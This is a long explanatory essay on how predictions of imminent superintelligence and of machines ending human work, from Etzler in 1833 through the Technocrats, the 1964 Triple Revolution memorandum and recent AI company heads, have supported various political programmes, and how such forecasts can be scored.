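# Predictions of Imminent Superintelligence and the Politics They Have Served

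## What is a prediction of imminent superintelligence, and how can it serve a political programme?

Superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses the best humans in almost all intellectual work. A prediction of imminent superintelligence is a public claim that somebody will build such a machine soon, within years or at most a few decades. Inventors, scientists and company heads have announced machines of this kind, or cruder ones that would end human labour, for almost two centuries. Socialists, Cold War governments, free-market radicals and campaigners for a halt to AI have built political programmes on the announcements. (A political programme here means a set of proposals about who should hold power, own wealth or make decisions.)

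### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually appears in these predictions as the step before superintelligence. Loosely, it means a machine that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person, but definitions differ a good deal. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites this definition alongside a much odder one. According to press reports of December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI only once it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for this across ten domains of thought. OpenAI's GPT-5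 scored 57% on that measure. What a prediction of "AGI by 2030" means therefore depends on which definition the speaker is using.

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument for how clever machines could lead to superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion and expected it to start within the twentieth century. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher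 David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) quotes the passage without that condition, although much of the later politics depends on it.

Chalmers also divides the argument into three steps: from machines to human-level AI, from there to AI more intelligent than any human, and finally to superintelligence, which Chalmers places at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Each step needs its own support, and all three assume that intelligence is one thing that can be compared between systems. Some critics accept the first two steps but dispute the last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes a view that hardware, data or diminishing returns could delay superintelligence until a decade or more after machines fully automate research.

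The singularity is the point at which its proponents expect an intelligence explosion to make the human future unpredictable. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Others use the word for any accelerating technological change or, very strictly, for speed and intelligence going to infinity. Chalmers uses it only for the intelligence explosion that Good described.

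Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, and note that forecasters often take it to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Unlike the other terms, it describes AI by its effect on society rather than by a particular ability. A machine much less versatile than a human could therefore be transformative, and a superintelligence might change very little if it never left its laboratory.

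### Capability, date and consequence

A full prediction includes a capability, a date and a social consequence, as in "By 2035 a machine will write any program that a professional can write, and most programmers will lose their jobs." Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count a statement about future AI as a prediction only if it is falsifiable, meaning that one would expect different things to happen if it were true than if it were false. They use "timeline" for a dated milestone and "scenario" for a conditional claim that if a certain kind of machine exists, a certain effect will follow. The example about programmers combines a timeline with a scenario, and either could be wrong while the other is right. For instance, the machine may arrive on time and programmers may still keep their jobs.

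Vagueness about the capability does the most damage, and the vague term is usually "human-level". Humans differ enormously from one another. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that there is also no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them with a machine, and no fixed allowance of time or tools. The paper concludes that the phrase cannot define a theoretical property at all. That may be right, but a forecaster only needs to name the people and the tasks in advance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes testing the machine and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school on the same ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, under the same conditions. Someone must still choose a threshold, because beating the median adult on all ten faculties is very different from reaching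 the 99th percentile on all ten. A speaker who promised only "human-level" AI could later choose whichever threshold suited.

The forecast date also depends on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though the two would sound like the same thing in a speech.

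Dates can become vague in a simpler way, because "within thirty years" moves forward with every new reader. Vinge had read a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. This can be checked, although "surprised" leaves the probability open. Chalmers defines another stock phrase, "before long," as within centuries, which few people in an audience would have guessed.

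The consequence tends to be the least carefully specified part of such a prediction. In 2026 several company heads said that the singularity had arrived, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of them, as far as he knew, had defined it. Marcus lists some possible definitions: technological growth that escapes human control, a merger of people with AI through brain-to-computer interfaces, a moment past which nobody can see ahead, or Good's intelligence explosion. Each would need a different test. Someone who uses the third definition offers no consequence to check, and also gives up any basis for saying which policy would cope with what follows.

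A predicted date can also mislead if it is unclear what is supposed to happen by then. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists from its wide deployment, and both from measurable effects on jobs or national power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains. Software can spread much faster, so AI may not take as long.

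A prediction can't be properly scored if its capability, date or consequence is vague. If the capability is loosely defined, the speaker can pick an easy test when the date arrives. If there is no date, the prediction can never fail. If only the consequence is vague, a referee can still judge whether the capability arrived on time, but not whether it had the consequence on which the policy was based.

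### One premise, four policies

Suppose that a cabinet meets and every minister accepts the same premise: within ten years machines will do all work. (The premise is invented, and it leaves the consequence blank, as many real ones do.)

The welfare minister reasons that because nobody will then earn a wage, and most households live on wages, the state must pay every adult a guaranteed income. This follows only if people deserve a living whether or not anyone needs their labour, which many voters don't believe.

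The defence minister takes the premise to mean that the first country with such machines will outproduce and outgun the rest, so the government should launch a publicly funded and directed national crash programme. That argument also depends on the further fact that rivals are close behind, and on the judgement that this country's supremacy is worth the expense and danger of a race.

The trade minister wants deregulation. If machines can make nearly everything, each year of delay deprives the public of a great many cheap goods, and rules cause delay. The minister must also judge that gaining this wealth sooner matters more than the harms the rules prevent, including harms to people who may see little of the wealth.

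The labour minister would ban the machines because workers whom nobody needs cannot strike, and many would lose their sense of purpose along with their pay. The case for a ban depends on valuing independence and usefulness above abundance, which is again a judgement about what matters, not a forecast.

No government could do all four. A ban rules out both the crash programme and the machines whose taxation would fund a guaranteed income, while deregulation leaves to private firms what the crash programme would put under state control. The labour minister also has to read the prediction as "will, unless somebody stops it", because a ban would fail if machines *will* do all work within ten years come what may. Chalmers includes such a condition in every step of the singularity argument, "absent defeaters", and counts deliberate prevention as a defeater. Political speakers often omit the condition,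 which leaves unclear whether they would accept it.

The premise still matters. If the forecast were a hundred years instead of ten, the welfare minister could set the budget aside. In wargames held in 2024, which Sarma and colleagues cite, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Sarma and colleagues also observe that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts may still reach different conclusions, because they weigh security against innovation differently. A forecast changes which options look sensible, but choosing among them also depends on priorities.

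### How a prediction does political work

Good's article opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." This makes building the machine look both necessary for survival and urgent. A parliament that believes it has two years will not wait for a commission that needs three. Such urgency is not always a trick. Sarma and colleagues endorse no particular date, but they say that if the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years are correct, governments would have to compress much of their preparation radically.

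A prediction can also make opposition look futile. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that laws against it only ensure that someone else gets there first. This is a claim about whether governments can agree on a rule and enforce it, and one could doubt that claim while accepting everything Vinge says about machines.

A prediction of imminent superintelligence can also support a claim about who should be in charge. If the future depends on a technology that few people understand, those few can seem like the natural people to guide it. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, finds this argument in essays by the heads of two AI companies. Definitions can have a similar effect less openly. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the companies' definitions of AGI "very clearly political instruments" and notes that OpenAI's directs attention to economically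 valuable work. That describes the effect fairly, but a definition's wording alone cannot prove intent.

Finally, talk of a distant future uses up time and attention. A legislature that spends its session discussing machines that will do all work has less time for the pay and safety of people working now. This common complaint has limited force, because any warning of a real danger draws attention away from something else.

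### Shared visions and predictions that change the outcome

Two ideas from sociology help explain how a forecast gains this kind of force. One is the sociotechnical imaginary, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's term for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to bring. Jasanoff and Kim first applied the term to nations and redefined it in 2015, as Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne recount in *Shaping the future*. Barkett applies it to companies. One person's forecast becomes part of an imaginary only when institutions repeat it, plan around it and treat it as the future that everyone wants. Barkett argues that nobody then needs to argue against other futures, because they no longer come up. Close reading can show how writers build such a vision but, as Barkett concedes, it cannot show whether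 readers believe it.

A self-fulfilling prediction helps to bring about what it predicts, for example by attracting money and staff. The sociologist Robert K. Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) gives the example of a sound bank in 1932 that fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their savings. Forecasts of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. Merton's definition covers only beliefs that were false at the start, but the wider sense is more useful for technology. Moore's law began as an observation about steady progress in computer chips and became a target for the whole industry, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Predictions about AI are partly self-fulfilling, because they can attract money for chips and researchers but cannot make an unworkable design work.

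Merton also mentions, in a footnote, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. Such prophecies make it hard to judge a forecaster's record, because a warning that leads governments to prevent a disaster will later look like a false alarm.

### Whether it is true, and whom it serves

Whether a prediction is true and whom it serves are separate questions that are easy to confuse, and both recur throughout this history. A motive for making a claim does not refute it, since a chip maker who forecasts booming demand may profit from saying so and also be right. A professor with nothing to sell may still be wrong by fifty years. To judge whether a prediction is true, one needs a stated capability, date and consequence, and then a record of what happened. To judge whom it served, one needs evidence of who gained money, votes or authority when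 people believed it, and whether they would have gained these anyway.

Whether a forecast is true and whose interests it serves are sometimes related. A forecast that brings a company investment may become more likely to come true because of that investment. A speaker who gains from being believed today also has little reason to say exactly what would prove the forecast wrong.

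## What politics have promises of an end to work supported since 1833?

The promise that machines will soon do all human work is much older than the computer. Like a prediction of superintelligence, it specifies a capability and usually a date, and it has obvious consequences for anyone who lives on wages. Since 1833 it has served communal socialists, engineers who wanted to run the country, and campaigners for a guaranteed income. Today both company heads and communists make versions of it.

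### Etzler's paradise

John Adolphus Etzler was a German engineer who settled in Pennsylvania in 1831. In *The Paradise within the Reach of All Men, without Labour*, Etzler (1833) promised to show "the means for creating a paradise within ten years". Everyone would have whatever they wanted without working or paying for it. People would live in palaces, travel a thousand miles in a day and cross the oceans on floating islands covered with gardens.

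Etzler wrote that no mechanism can create power, so what matters is how much nature already offers, and applying it is "of secondary importance". From experience with ships and Dutch windmills, he estimated that wind supplies about one horsepower for every 100 square feet of sail, so a line of sails 200 feet high and a mile long would catch 10,000 horsepower. He counted a horse as ten men and doubled the result because men must rest for half the day, which made 200,000 men per mile of sail. With one such line on every square mile of the globe, oceans and poles included, the wind could do 80,000 times the work of all the men on earth. Tides, waves and sunlight, which mirrors would focus to boil water, would add still more. He proposed storing power by pumping water up to a pond while the wind blew and letting it fall onto a wheel when the wind dropped, as pumped-storage power stations do now.

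At best, Etzler showed that there would be enough energy. He did not show that a machine could use it to sew a coat or cook a dinner, and he left most of the description of the machines to a sequel.

Etzler was much clearer about who should own the machines. He reasoned that one machine with a few attendants could supply many thousands of families, so if private individuals ran it, the price of labour would fall almost to nothing and violence would follow. He thought the government might take on the task, but only once the idea was popular. He therefore proposed an association that would sell shares for no more than the price of a lottery ticket, so that rich and poor could both join. Members would settle most matters by majority vote and divide the profits every year. The draft constitution also gave any inventor a tenth of the benefits of an invention for ten years and a twentieth forever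 after. Etzler would have been the first to qualify, although he wrote in his preface that he wanted no part in the money affairs.

Etzler got the ten-year date from a calculation about machines that make machines. The first establishment, for 3,000 or 4,000 people, would cost $200,000 to $300,000. After a year of preparation, one man with the machinery would do the work of 1,000 men, worth $200 each, or $200,000 a year. The machinery could also make nine copies of itself each year, which would give ten establishments in the third year, 100 in the fourth and 1,000 in the fifth, with revenue of $200 million. By then a $20 share would have grown to $20,000, and five more years at that rate would cover the world. The multiplication is correct, but Etzler had tested neither the thousandfold output nor the nine copies. He also valued everything the machines made at the old price of labour, although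 by his own argument machines could push that price almost to nothing.

He added that only "ignorance, prejudice, and dull adherence to custom" would be to blame if paradise failed to arrive, so no delay could count as evidence against the machines.

The American government never took up the plan, and Etzler found his audience in Britain. The socialist Robert Owen, who had made his money in cotton mills, had worried for years that machinery was putting skilled adults out of work. Yet he needed machinery to produce the abundance he wanted people to share. Owen had promised a comfortable life for less than three hours' work a day, and in 1835 he praised Etzler for promising much more. Owen's newspaper printed extracts from the book. Some working people objected that there were already too many machines. Etzler answered them with a one-act play in which Mr Grudge makes this complaint and Mr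 Clear advises workers to put a pound, or their labour, into a joint-stock company.

Etzler and his partner Conrad Stollmeyer founded the Tropical Emigration Society, which had about 1,500 shareholders by 1845 and planned a settlement in Venezuela. A machine called the Satellite would do the farming. The historian Steven Stoll describes it in *The Great Delusion* (2009) as an iron frame nearly forty feet long that could plough, sow, fell trees or dig ditches while ropes dragged it in circles. Twelve windmills would lift water into a reservoir, and the falling water would turn the wheel that pulled the ropes.

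The society tested the Satellite near Oxford on 22 September 1845 before a crowd of 800. The mechanic had built a smaller version with no windmills or reservoir, and a steam engine pulled it on a 600-foot rope. It moved at less than three miles an hour and ploughed eighty acres in three days. Stollmeyer called this a success. The trial showed that a stationary engine could drag a plough in any direction, but it did not test the claim of free power from the wind, on which everything else depended. According to Stoll, members who had hoped for a miracle placed their hopes in Venezuela instead.

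About 250 people sailed there in two ships and landed on a tropical beach with few provisions. Hunger and disease killed some, and the survivors moved to Trinidad. The settlement had failed by 1846, and Etzler disappeared from the historical record.

Henry David Thoreau had reviewed the book in 1843, just as the ten years ran out. In *Paradise (To Be) Regained*, he remarked that there were "no signs of Eden yet" because the funds to begin were lacking. He enjoyed Etzler's ambition and did not challenge most of the physics, but he caught a mistake about waves. Etzler had used averages for wind and tide but the extreme height for waves, and so calculated that waves had a hundred times the power of the wind that raises them.

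Thoreau cared more about the moral side of Etzler's scheme. Etzler had written that people in the new buildings would get their daily necessities "by a short turn of some crank". Thoreau answered that people needed to turn the crank within, and that they could postpone labour but never escape it. He also complained that the scheme required "time, men, and money", whereas he believed a true reformer begins alone and at once.

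In *Thoreau and Etzler*, Linstromberg and Ballowe trace the disagreement to Etzler's debt to the French socialist Charles Fourier. Fourier believed that people are naturally inclined to cooperate and that bad institutions prevent them, so he wanted to change the institutions first. Thoreau thought that no institution would work until individuals had reformed themselves. He also denied that machinery could make any really important work easier, which has proved wrong. He was shrewder about the materials Etzler needed, which ranged from iron, copper and wood to a union of open-minded men. Thoreau suspected that the men would be the hardest to find. In Venezuela, the settlers lacked food and competent leadership long before the efficiency of windmills could matter.

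### Rule by engineers

A century later a similar way of counting supported a very different politics. Howard Scott, an engineer with no formal higher education, had started an energy survey of North America in 1919 with the Technical Alliance, which broke up in 1921 before finishing it. During the Depression he revived the survey at Columbia University with Walter Rautenstrauch, a professor of industrial engineering there. Time's *Technocrat* reported that about three dozen unemployed engineers, architects and draftsmen were doing the work. The movement called itself Technocracy and wanted the country to be run by its 300,000 engineers and technical experts.

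Scott's staff measured production in energy instead of dollars. According to Time, they counted one person's eight-hour day as 1.5 million foot-pounds (a foot-pound is the work of lifting one pound by one foot). A one-horsepower motor does nearly 16 million foot-pounds in eight hours, so it equals between ten and eleven workers, close to Etzler's ratio of ten men to a horse. Both ratios are fair for lifting and hauling, but nobody can use them to calculate how many weavers or bookkeepers a machine will replace.

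The Technocrats still drew startling conclusions. In June 1932 Scott told the American Statistical Association that industrial employment had peaked in 1919 while output kept growing, according to a history from San José State University. Time's *Technocrats* gives the peak as 1918 and reports the group's claim that half of the 12 to 14 million unemployed would stay out of work even if factories returned to the record output of 1929. The Technocrats also claimed that a hundred men in fewer than a dozen plants could make all the bricks the country needed, and that workers could produce every commodity Americans required by working only 660 hours a year each, or about thirteen a week.

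If so little labour was enough, most people could no longer earn the wages they needed to buy what the machines made. The Technocrats concluded that the "price system" was finished. The Technocrats Magazine (1933) told readers to expect a revolt of the unemployed, half the population losing its homes, unemployment doubling and tripling, and the repudiation of debts. The Technocrats proposed a currency that stood for units of energy, in an economy managed by engineers. This plan treats all of economic life as a technical problem. Engineers can work out the cheapest way to make bricks, but they have no special authority on whether a town should use them to build a school or a prison.

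Technocracy spread very quickly. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* puts membership of its clubs at perhaps a quarter of a million in early 1933, when at least a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. Its vagueness helped because, as *Time* observed, each man saw in it what he wished for. Radical trade unionists Scott had once associated with saw it as a new way to fight capitalism.

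Technocracy lost its standing almost as fast. John Van Deventer, editor of the trade magazine *Iron Age*, checked the survey and found it full of errors, according to *Denouement*, a short history of the movement's decline. Scott had claimed that output per worker in the iron industry had risen 650-fold in fifty years, but the real increase was 23-fold. He had also claimed that a flour worker could produce 30,000 barrels a day, when the true figure was 500. A movement that claimed power because of its technical competence could hardly survive errors this large. Outsiders couldn't check the rest, because the Technocrats had about 50 charts ready to display and said that 300 more were too significant to reveal.

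On 13 January 1933 Scott tried to explain himself in a speech broadcast by radio across the country. Time's *Technocracy's Week* reported that his audience at the Hotel Pierre in New York was 400 bankers, industrialists, artists and economists. American Heritage calls the speech a grave mistake. According to Temple (1944), whose account is openly hostile, Columbia hurried to deny any connection with him and many of his co-workers left. In the movement's own *History and Purpose of Technocracy*, a correspondent questioning Scott dates the break with Columbia to the same month and raises a recurring criticism, that the Technocrats would not explain how the engineers were supposed to come to power.

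The forecast of collapse failed too. That winter was the low point of the Depression, and unemployment never doubled from there, let alone tripled. President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal kept the price system, which the Technocrats had said could not work. This weakens the reply a loyal Technocrat could make, that the magazine had predicted ruin only "unless a vast change is made" and that the New Deal was such a change.

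### The Triple Revolution

The next version of the promise came in March 1964, when some 35 intellectuals and activists, among them the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution* (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). They wanted neither communes nor rule by engineers. The memorandum described revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", meaning production run by computers joined to self-regulating machines. It is mostly about cybernation and relies on official statistics, which makes its case much easier to check than Scott's.

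They expected productivity growth to speed up. Output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5% a year in 1961, 1962 and 1963, well above both the postwar and the longer historical average. They also said that a durable machine could already cost as little as a third of the annual wage of the worker it replaced.

When each worker produces more, the country must buy more to keep everyone employed. The committee calculated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year to stop unemployment from rising, and by another $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level. Demand had not kept up. Official unemployment had been at or above 5.5% since the start of the decade, and was about 15% for teenagers and 30% for Black teenagers. The committee thought these figures were too low because the official count leaves out people who have given up looking for work. It estimated that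 more than eight million people wanted jobs and had none, twice the official number.

Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, the committee credited only about 200,000, less than 5%, to private industry "through its own efforts". Well over half were in the public sector, mostly in teaching. The quoted phrase matters because it seems to exclude private jobs that depended on government contracts. The committee believed that military and space spending employed six to eight million people directly and at least as many again indirectly.

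Most Americans could buy things only because they had jobs. Someone who loses a job buys less, which puts other people out of work, so poverty could persist even though factories could supply everybody. The committee concluded that the main economic problem was now distribution rather than production. It asked the government to guarantee every individual and family an adequate income "as a matter of right", in place of unemployment insurance and relief.

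The committee applied the same reasoning to civil rights. The March on Washington had demanded jobs as well as freedom, but the committee argued that Black workers were trying to enter a world of work that was vanishing even for white workers. It called promises of jobs "a cruel and dangerous hoax". A movement that accepted this forecast would have had to give up one of its central demands, or at least expect little from it.

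For the transition, the memorandum proposed 100,000 additional teachers a year, up to a million low-cost homes annually, mass transit, redistributive taxes and $2 billion or more a year of public works. Government would use its licensing power to regulate the speed of cybernation, and democratically controlled planning agencies would direct the whole program. The committee was encouraged by planning in Western Europe, not by Soviet hopes of planning by computer. By its own estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 jobs per billion dollars, $2 billion of public works would employ at most 400,000 people, a small part of the eight million. The committee wrote that it would be deceptive to present such spending as a route to full employment. Two of the signers, the economist Robert Theobald and the activist James Boggs, objected even to these measures, arguing in a footnote that they belonged to the age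 of scarcity because machines would take the new jobs too.

The next day the *New York Times* put the guaranteed income on its front page and mentioned public employment only on page twenty. *Fully Automated Luxury Socialism* (Elrod, 2018) points out, however, that most of the committee's analysis and proposals came from a 1962 report by Donald Michael, who coined the word "cybernation". Michael never mentioned a guaranteed income and called for public works instead. Elrod also reads the memorandum as a case for public jobs supplemented by cash. The list of projects supports that reading, but the committee described the right to an income as essential and expected people to do without conventional employment in the long run. Walter Reuther of the autoworkers' union instead bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace workers with machines, and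 the main union federation campaigned for a thirty-hour week.

Unemployment then fell, reaching 3.4% by the end of the decade, according to an essay in The American Interest. Johnson had meanwhile appointed a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which reported in 1966. The commission considered the idea that the country was on the verge of an economic transformation and wrote, "We dissent from this view." It found that the jump in productivity was less significant than it had looked and had causes besides technology. Its survey of the 36 largest industries suggested that 16 would probably see no automation in the next ten years. The commission blamed the earlier unemployment on the government's failure to spend or cut taxes enough to keep the economy growing.

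The Vietnam War may have caused much of the fall in unemployment. The committee had said that military spending was hiding the true scale of unemployment, so a fall during a military build-up doesn't refute them outright, but it does count against their claim that nobody could raise demand fast enough to employ everyone. Events after the war are stronger evidence against them. According to Elrod, the share of adults working or looking for work rose from 59% in 1963 to 67% in the late 1990s. The committee had cited a decline in that share as proof that people were giving up, but the decline had stopped by the time the memorandum appeared.

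The average does not show how much the makeup of the workforce changed. Between 1964 and 2000, men's participation fell from 81% to 75% while women's rose from 39% to 60%. Over fifty years, manufacturing shrank from 27% to 9% of all jobs, and service jobs, many of them badly paid, replaced those lost. Elrod adds that cheap labour gave service firms little reason to buy machines. So the committee was right that many factory jobs would disappear, although trade accounted for some of the loss, but badly wrong that nothing in the private economy would replace them.

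The commission rejected the committee's forecast but agreed with some of its policies. *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission's report, recommended a minimum family income and public employment for people who could not find other work. Someone can favour an income guarantee because poverty is bad and the country can afford to end it, without predicting when machines will do everything. Because the 1964 committee based its proposal on an imminent transformation, opponents could easily dismiss it when unemployment fell.

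### Dividends, high incomes and luxury communism

Proposals for a guaranteed income returned with machine learning, now with support from some of the richest employers in the country. Elrod quotes Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, as saying in November 2016 that there was "a pretty good chance" of a universal basic income because of automation. The following year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, endorsed cash payments from a sovereign wealth fund.

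Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set out a fuller version in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He expected AI to push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero and to move power from workers to the owners of capital. He therefore proposed an annual tax of 2.5% on the market value of large companies, payable in shares, and on the value of privately held land, payable in cash. The money and shares would go into a national fund that paid every adult an annual dividend. Etzler had also expected the price of labour to collapse and wanted everyone to hold shares, but workers had to buy into his plan, and members governed the machines by vote. Altman's fund would include everyone automatically and leave the companies running the machines. Citizens would gain an interest in rising share prices, which Altman saw as an advantage, though a critic might expect it to weaken regulation.

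Musk has since moved from basic income to what he calls "universal high income", a payment large enough for people to live well. In November 2025 he predicted that work would be optional within ten to twenty years. The phrase leaves open who would own the machines and whether a government could withdraw the payment from people who displeased it, and the livelihood of anyone without a job or shares would depend entirely on the answers.

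On the left, the British writer Aaron Bastani turned the promise into a slogan with the title of his book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). The American Interest places him among the heirs of the 1964 committee who expect automation to bring down capitalism. He would use the new abundance mainly to provide free public services such as housing, transport and health care, because he argues that cash payments leave people dependent on markets. Elrod similarly argues that an income guarantee will mostly keep existing power relations in place if private employment remains the only path to a good life, so he wants a larger public sector and stronger unions.

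Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a more conventional programme. His committee staff estimated in October 2025 that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, and he called for a tax on robots and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Reuther's contemporaries would have recognised the shorter week. Unlike Musk's proposal, it helps only people who still have jobs.

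### The evidence now, and what would settle it

Free Systems' *The Cybernation Revolution*, a blog post about the politics of AI, treats the 1964 memorandum as a cautionary tale but holds that this time could be different. It cites coding agents, AI systems that write software on request. No machine of 1964 could do that, but the 1964 committee had evidence about capability too. It cited Secretary of Labor Willard Wirtz's statement that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma. Evidence about what machines can do is not enough without evidence about what happens to people's jobs.

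By the committee's own measures, recent figures do not look like the start of an economy without workers. Output per hour in American businesses has lately grown by roughly 2% to 3% a year, below the 3.5% that impressed the committee. Unemployment was 4.4% in September 2025, more than a percentage point below the rate that alarmed it.

Labour's share of American national income, meaning the part that goes to workers in pay and benefits, looks more like what Altman predicted. It has declined over several decades, although the decline began long before the present AI systems existed. The committee did not use this measure. For inequality it cited the share of income going to the poorest fifth of the population, which had fallen only from 4.9% to 4.7% in two decades. A falling labour share may reflect automation, but it can also reflect weak unions or companies with the power to charge high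 prices, and workers' pay can rise while their share falls. The decline strengthens the case for spreading the ownership of capital more than it supports a forecast that jobs will disappear.

Faster productivity growth would be better evidence if it lasted. The surge of 1961 to 1963 followed a recession, and firms recovering from a recession often get more from their existing staff and equipment. Growth above 3.5% that continued through the next downturn and recovery would be hard to explain that way. Even then, it would show only that workers were producing more. The committee wrongly assumed that higher output per worker must leave fewer people in work.

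Decisive evidence would come from a period of strong demand. In the 1960s people found jobs once the government and consumers spent more. If output rose briskly in the 2030s while the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work kept falling, and tax cuts or public spending failed to reverse the fall, the commission's 1966 answer would no longer hold. (Counting only those ages keeps the effects of an ageing population from being mistaken for automation.) It would also matter where displaced workers went. After 1964 they or their children found work in services. Theobald and Boggs predicted that machines would take the new openings too, but they were wrong about the machines of their time. Their prediction would hold for AI if firms began to create new kinds of work and gave most of it to AI from the start, and pay fell even in occupations that AI had not yet entered.

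## What did the founders of AI predict, and what came of it?

*The Triple Revolution* warned about machines that could run a factory. By 1964 the founders of artificial intelligence had already predicted machines that could do anything a human mind can. Critics still quote these predictions to show that AI researchers cannot reliably predict dates. The critics are mostly right about the dates, but some of the quotations mean something different in context, and a magazine may have invented one of the most famous.

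### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, addressed the Operations Research Society of America at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. (Operations research uses mathematics to improve practical decisions, such as how to schedule a factory.) He had written the speech with Allen Newell of the Carnegie Institute of Technology and RAND, and it appeared in print as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They claimed that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" such machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. That claim has no date, but they also made four predictions for the next ten years:

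1. A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules keep it out.
2. A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem in mathematics.
3. A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most psychological theories will be computer programs, or qualitative descriptions of what such programs are like.

All four predictions had failed by November 1967. Those about chess and mathematics came true decades later, the one about psychology is still false, and the one about music is too vague to judge.

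Two years before the deadline for the chess prediction, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Simon and Newell's own program in 35 moves, and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Sullivan (1997) scored the list of predictions that October in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* and noted that the match was not for the official title, which is a small objection, since most people considered Kasparov the best player alive.

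A geometry program's proof seemed for a while to be an early candidate for the predicted theorem, but it was not new. The program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image, without drawing any extra lines. W. Ross Ashby, a leading authority in the field, wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed this proof. I. J. Good also used it, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), as an example of a program improving on its programmers. Dreyfus looked up the history and found the same proof credited to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. The program's designer had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but that did not happen.

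Sullivan's best match for the prediction was a 1996 result, in which reasoning software at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, an algebra question that had puzzled mathematicians for more than 60 years. Results from 2026 are more clearly important, and they amply meet the prediction, nearly sixty years after its deadline. In May, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In October, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer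 can check every step. Simon and Newell had also asked the machine to *discover* its theorem, and Sullivan had marked the Robbins proof down because a person had posed the problem. Even this stricter condition now looks satisfied. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI in November, that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. The exponent was formalised in Lean. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2, so the model had to find the right statement as well as the proof.

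Simon already had an example of computer music in mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a blog post that quotes the speech at length, includes a passage about a University of Illinois computer that composed in the style of Palestrina. Someone Simon considered a competent judge had told him the music was "aesthetically interesting". Software now writes songs in almost any style on request. But Simon and Newell named no critics and set no standard for "considerable" value, so admirers and detractors of machine music can both claim to be right.

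The psychology prediction looks easier to meet, because a description of a program's characteristics would count. Computer models did become influential in the study of thought, but psychology also includes child development, personality and mental illness, and most theories in those areas have never taken the form of a program or a description of one.

### "Any work that a man can do"

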